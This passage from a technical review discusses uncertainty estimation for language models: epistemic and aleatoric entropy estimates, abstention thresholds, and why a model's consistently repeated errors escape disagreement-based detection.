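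With too few informative auxiliary questions, the method can thus understate epistemic uncertainty, as mean-field VI does by treating weights as independent. This doesn't affect a rule based on total entropy, which the method computes separately. A rule based on the epistemic estimate would answer too often at a threshold meant for the exact value, and it could also rank questions wrongly if the understatement varied between them.

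Jayasekera and colleagues tested abstention with the aleatoric estimate. Its error has the opposite sign and would cause too many refusals at a fixed threshold. On two groups of questions from the academic test MMLU, the answers that remained after filtering by this estimate were more accurate than those that remained after filtering by total entropy. The epistemic estimate was less dependable in their tests on unfamiliar questions. It beat total entropy in four of six dataset pairings, but it was worse than chance in three of the six.

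The one-sided guarantee also assumes that the model behaves like a Bayesian one. Real language models are sensitive to the order of examples, so Jayasekera and colleagues average over shuffled prompts and discard auxiliary questions that change the prediction too much. They acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't prove the assumption holds.

### Errors that one model repeats

The strongest reason to want a posterior over weights is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Its answer entropy is then zero, just as it is when the model is consistently right, so no entropy threshold can separate the two cases. If a model gives the same answer every time on 800 of 1,000 questions and is wrong on 60 of those, a system based only on disagreement can't reduce the error rate on answered questions below 7.5 per cent without abstaining on everything. In Arana and colleagues' data,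 right answers were heavily concentrated at zero entropy, but they overlapped with wrong answers enough to leave entropy well short of a perfect signal.

Samples from a weight posterior could expose such an error if other plausible weights gave a different answer. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison indirectly supports this. On their questions, a method that checks for agreement between different language models had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy, which samples a single model. However, different models aren't draws from one posterior, since they also differ in design and training data.

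If the training data repeat a falsehood often enough, nearly all plausible weights will reproduce it, so even the exact posterior will be confident in it. Draws from an adapter posterior may share mistakes in the pretrained weights, and draws from a mean-field fit may be too similar to give different answers. A probe can sometimes catch a repeated error without a posterior, because its training labels show which confident answers were wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, probes and semantic entropy had almost the same average risk on the original models at TruthRL's coverage.
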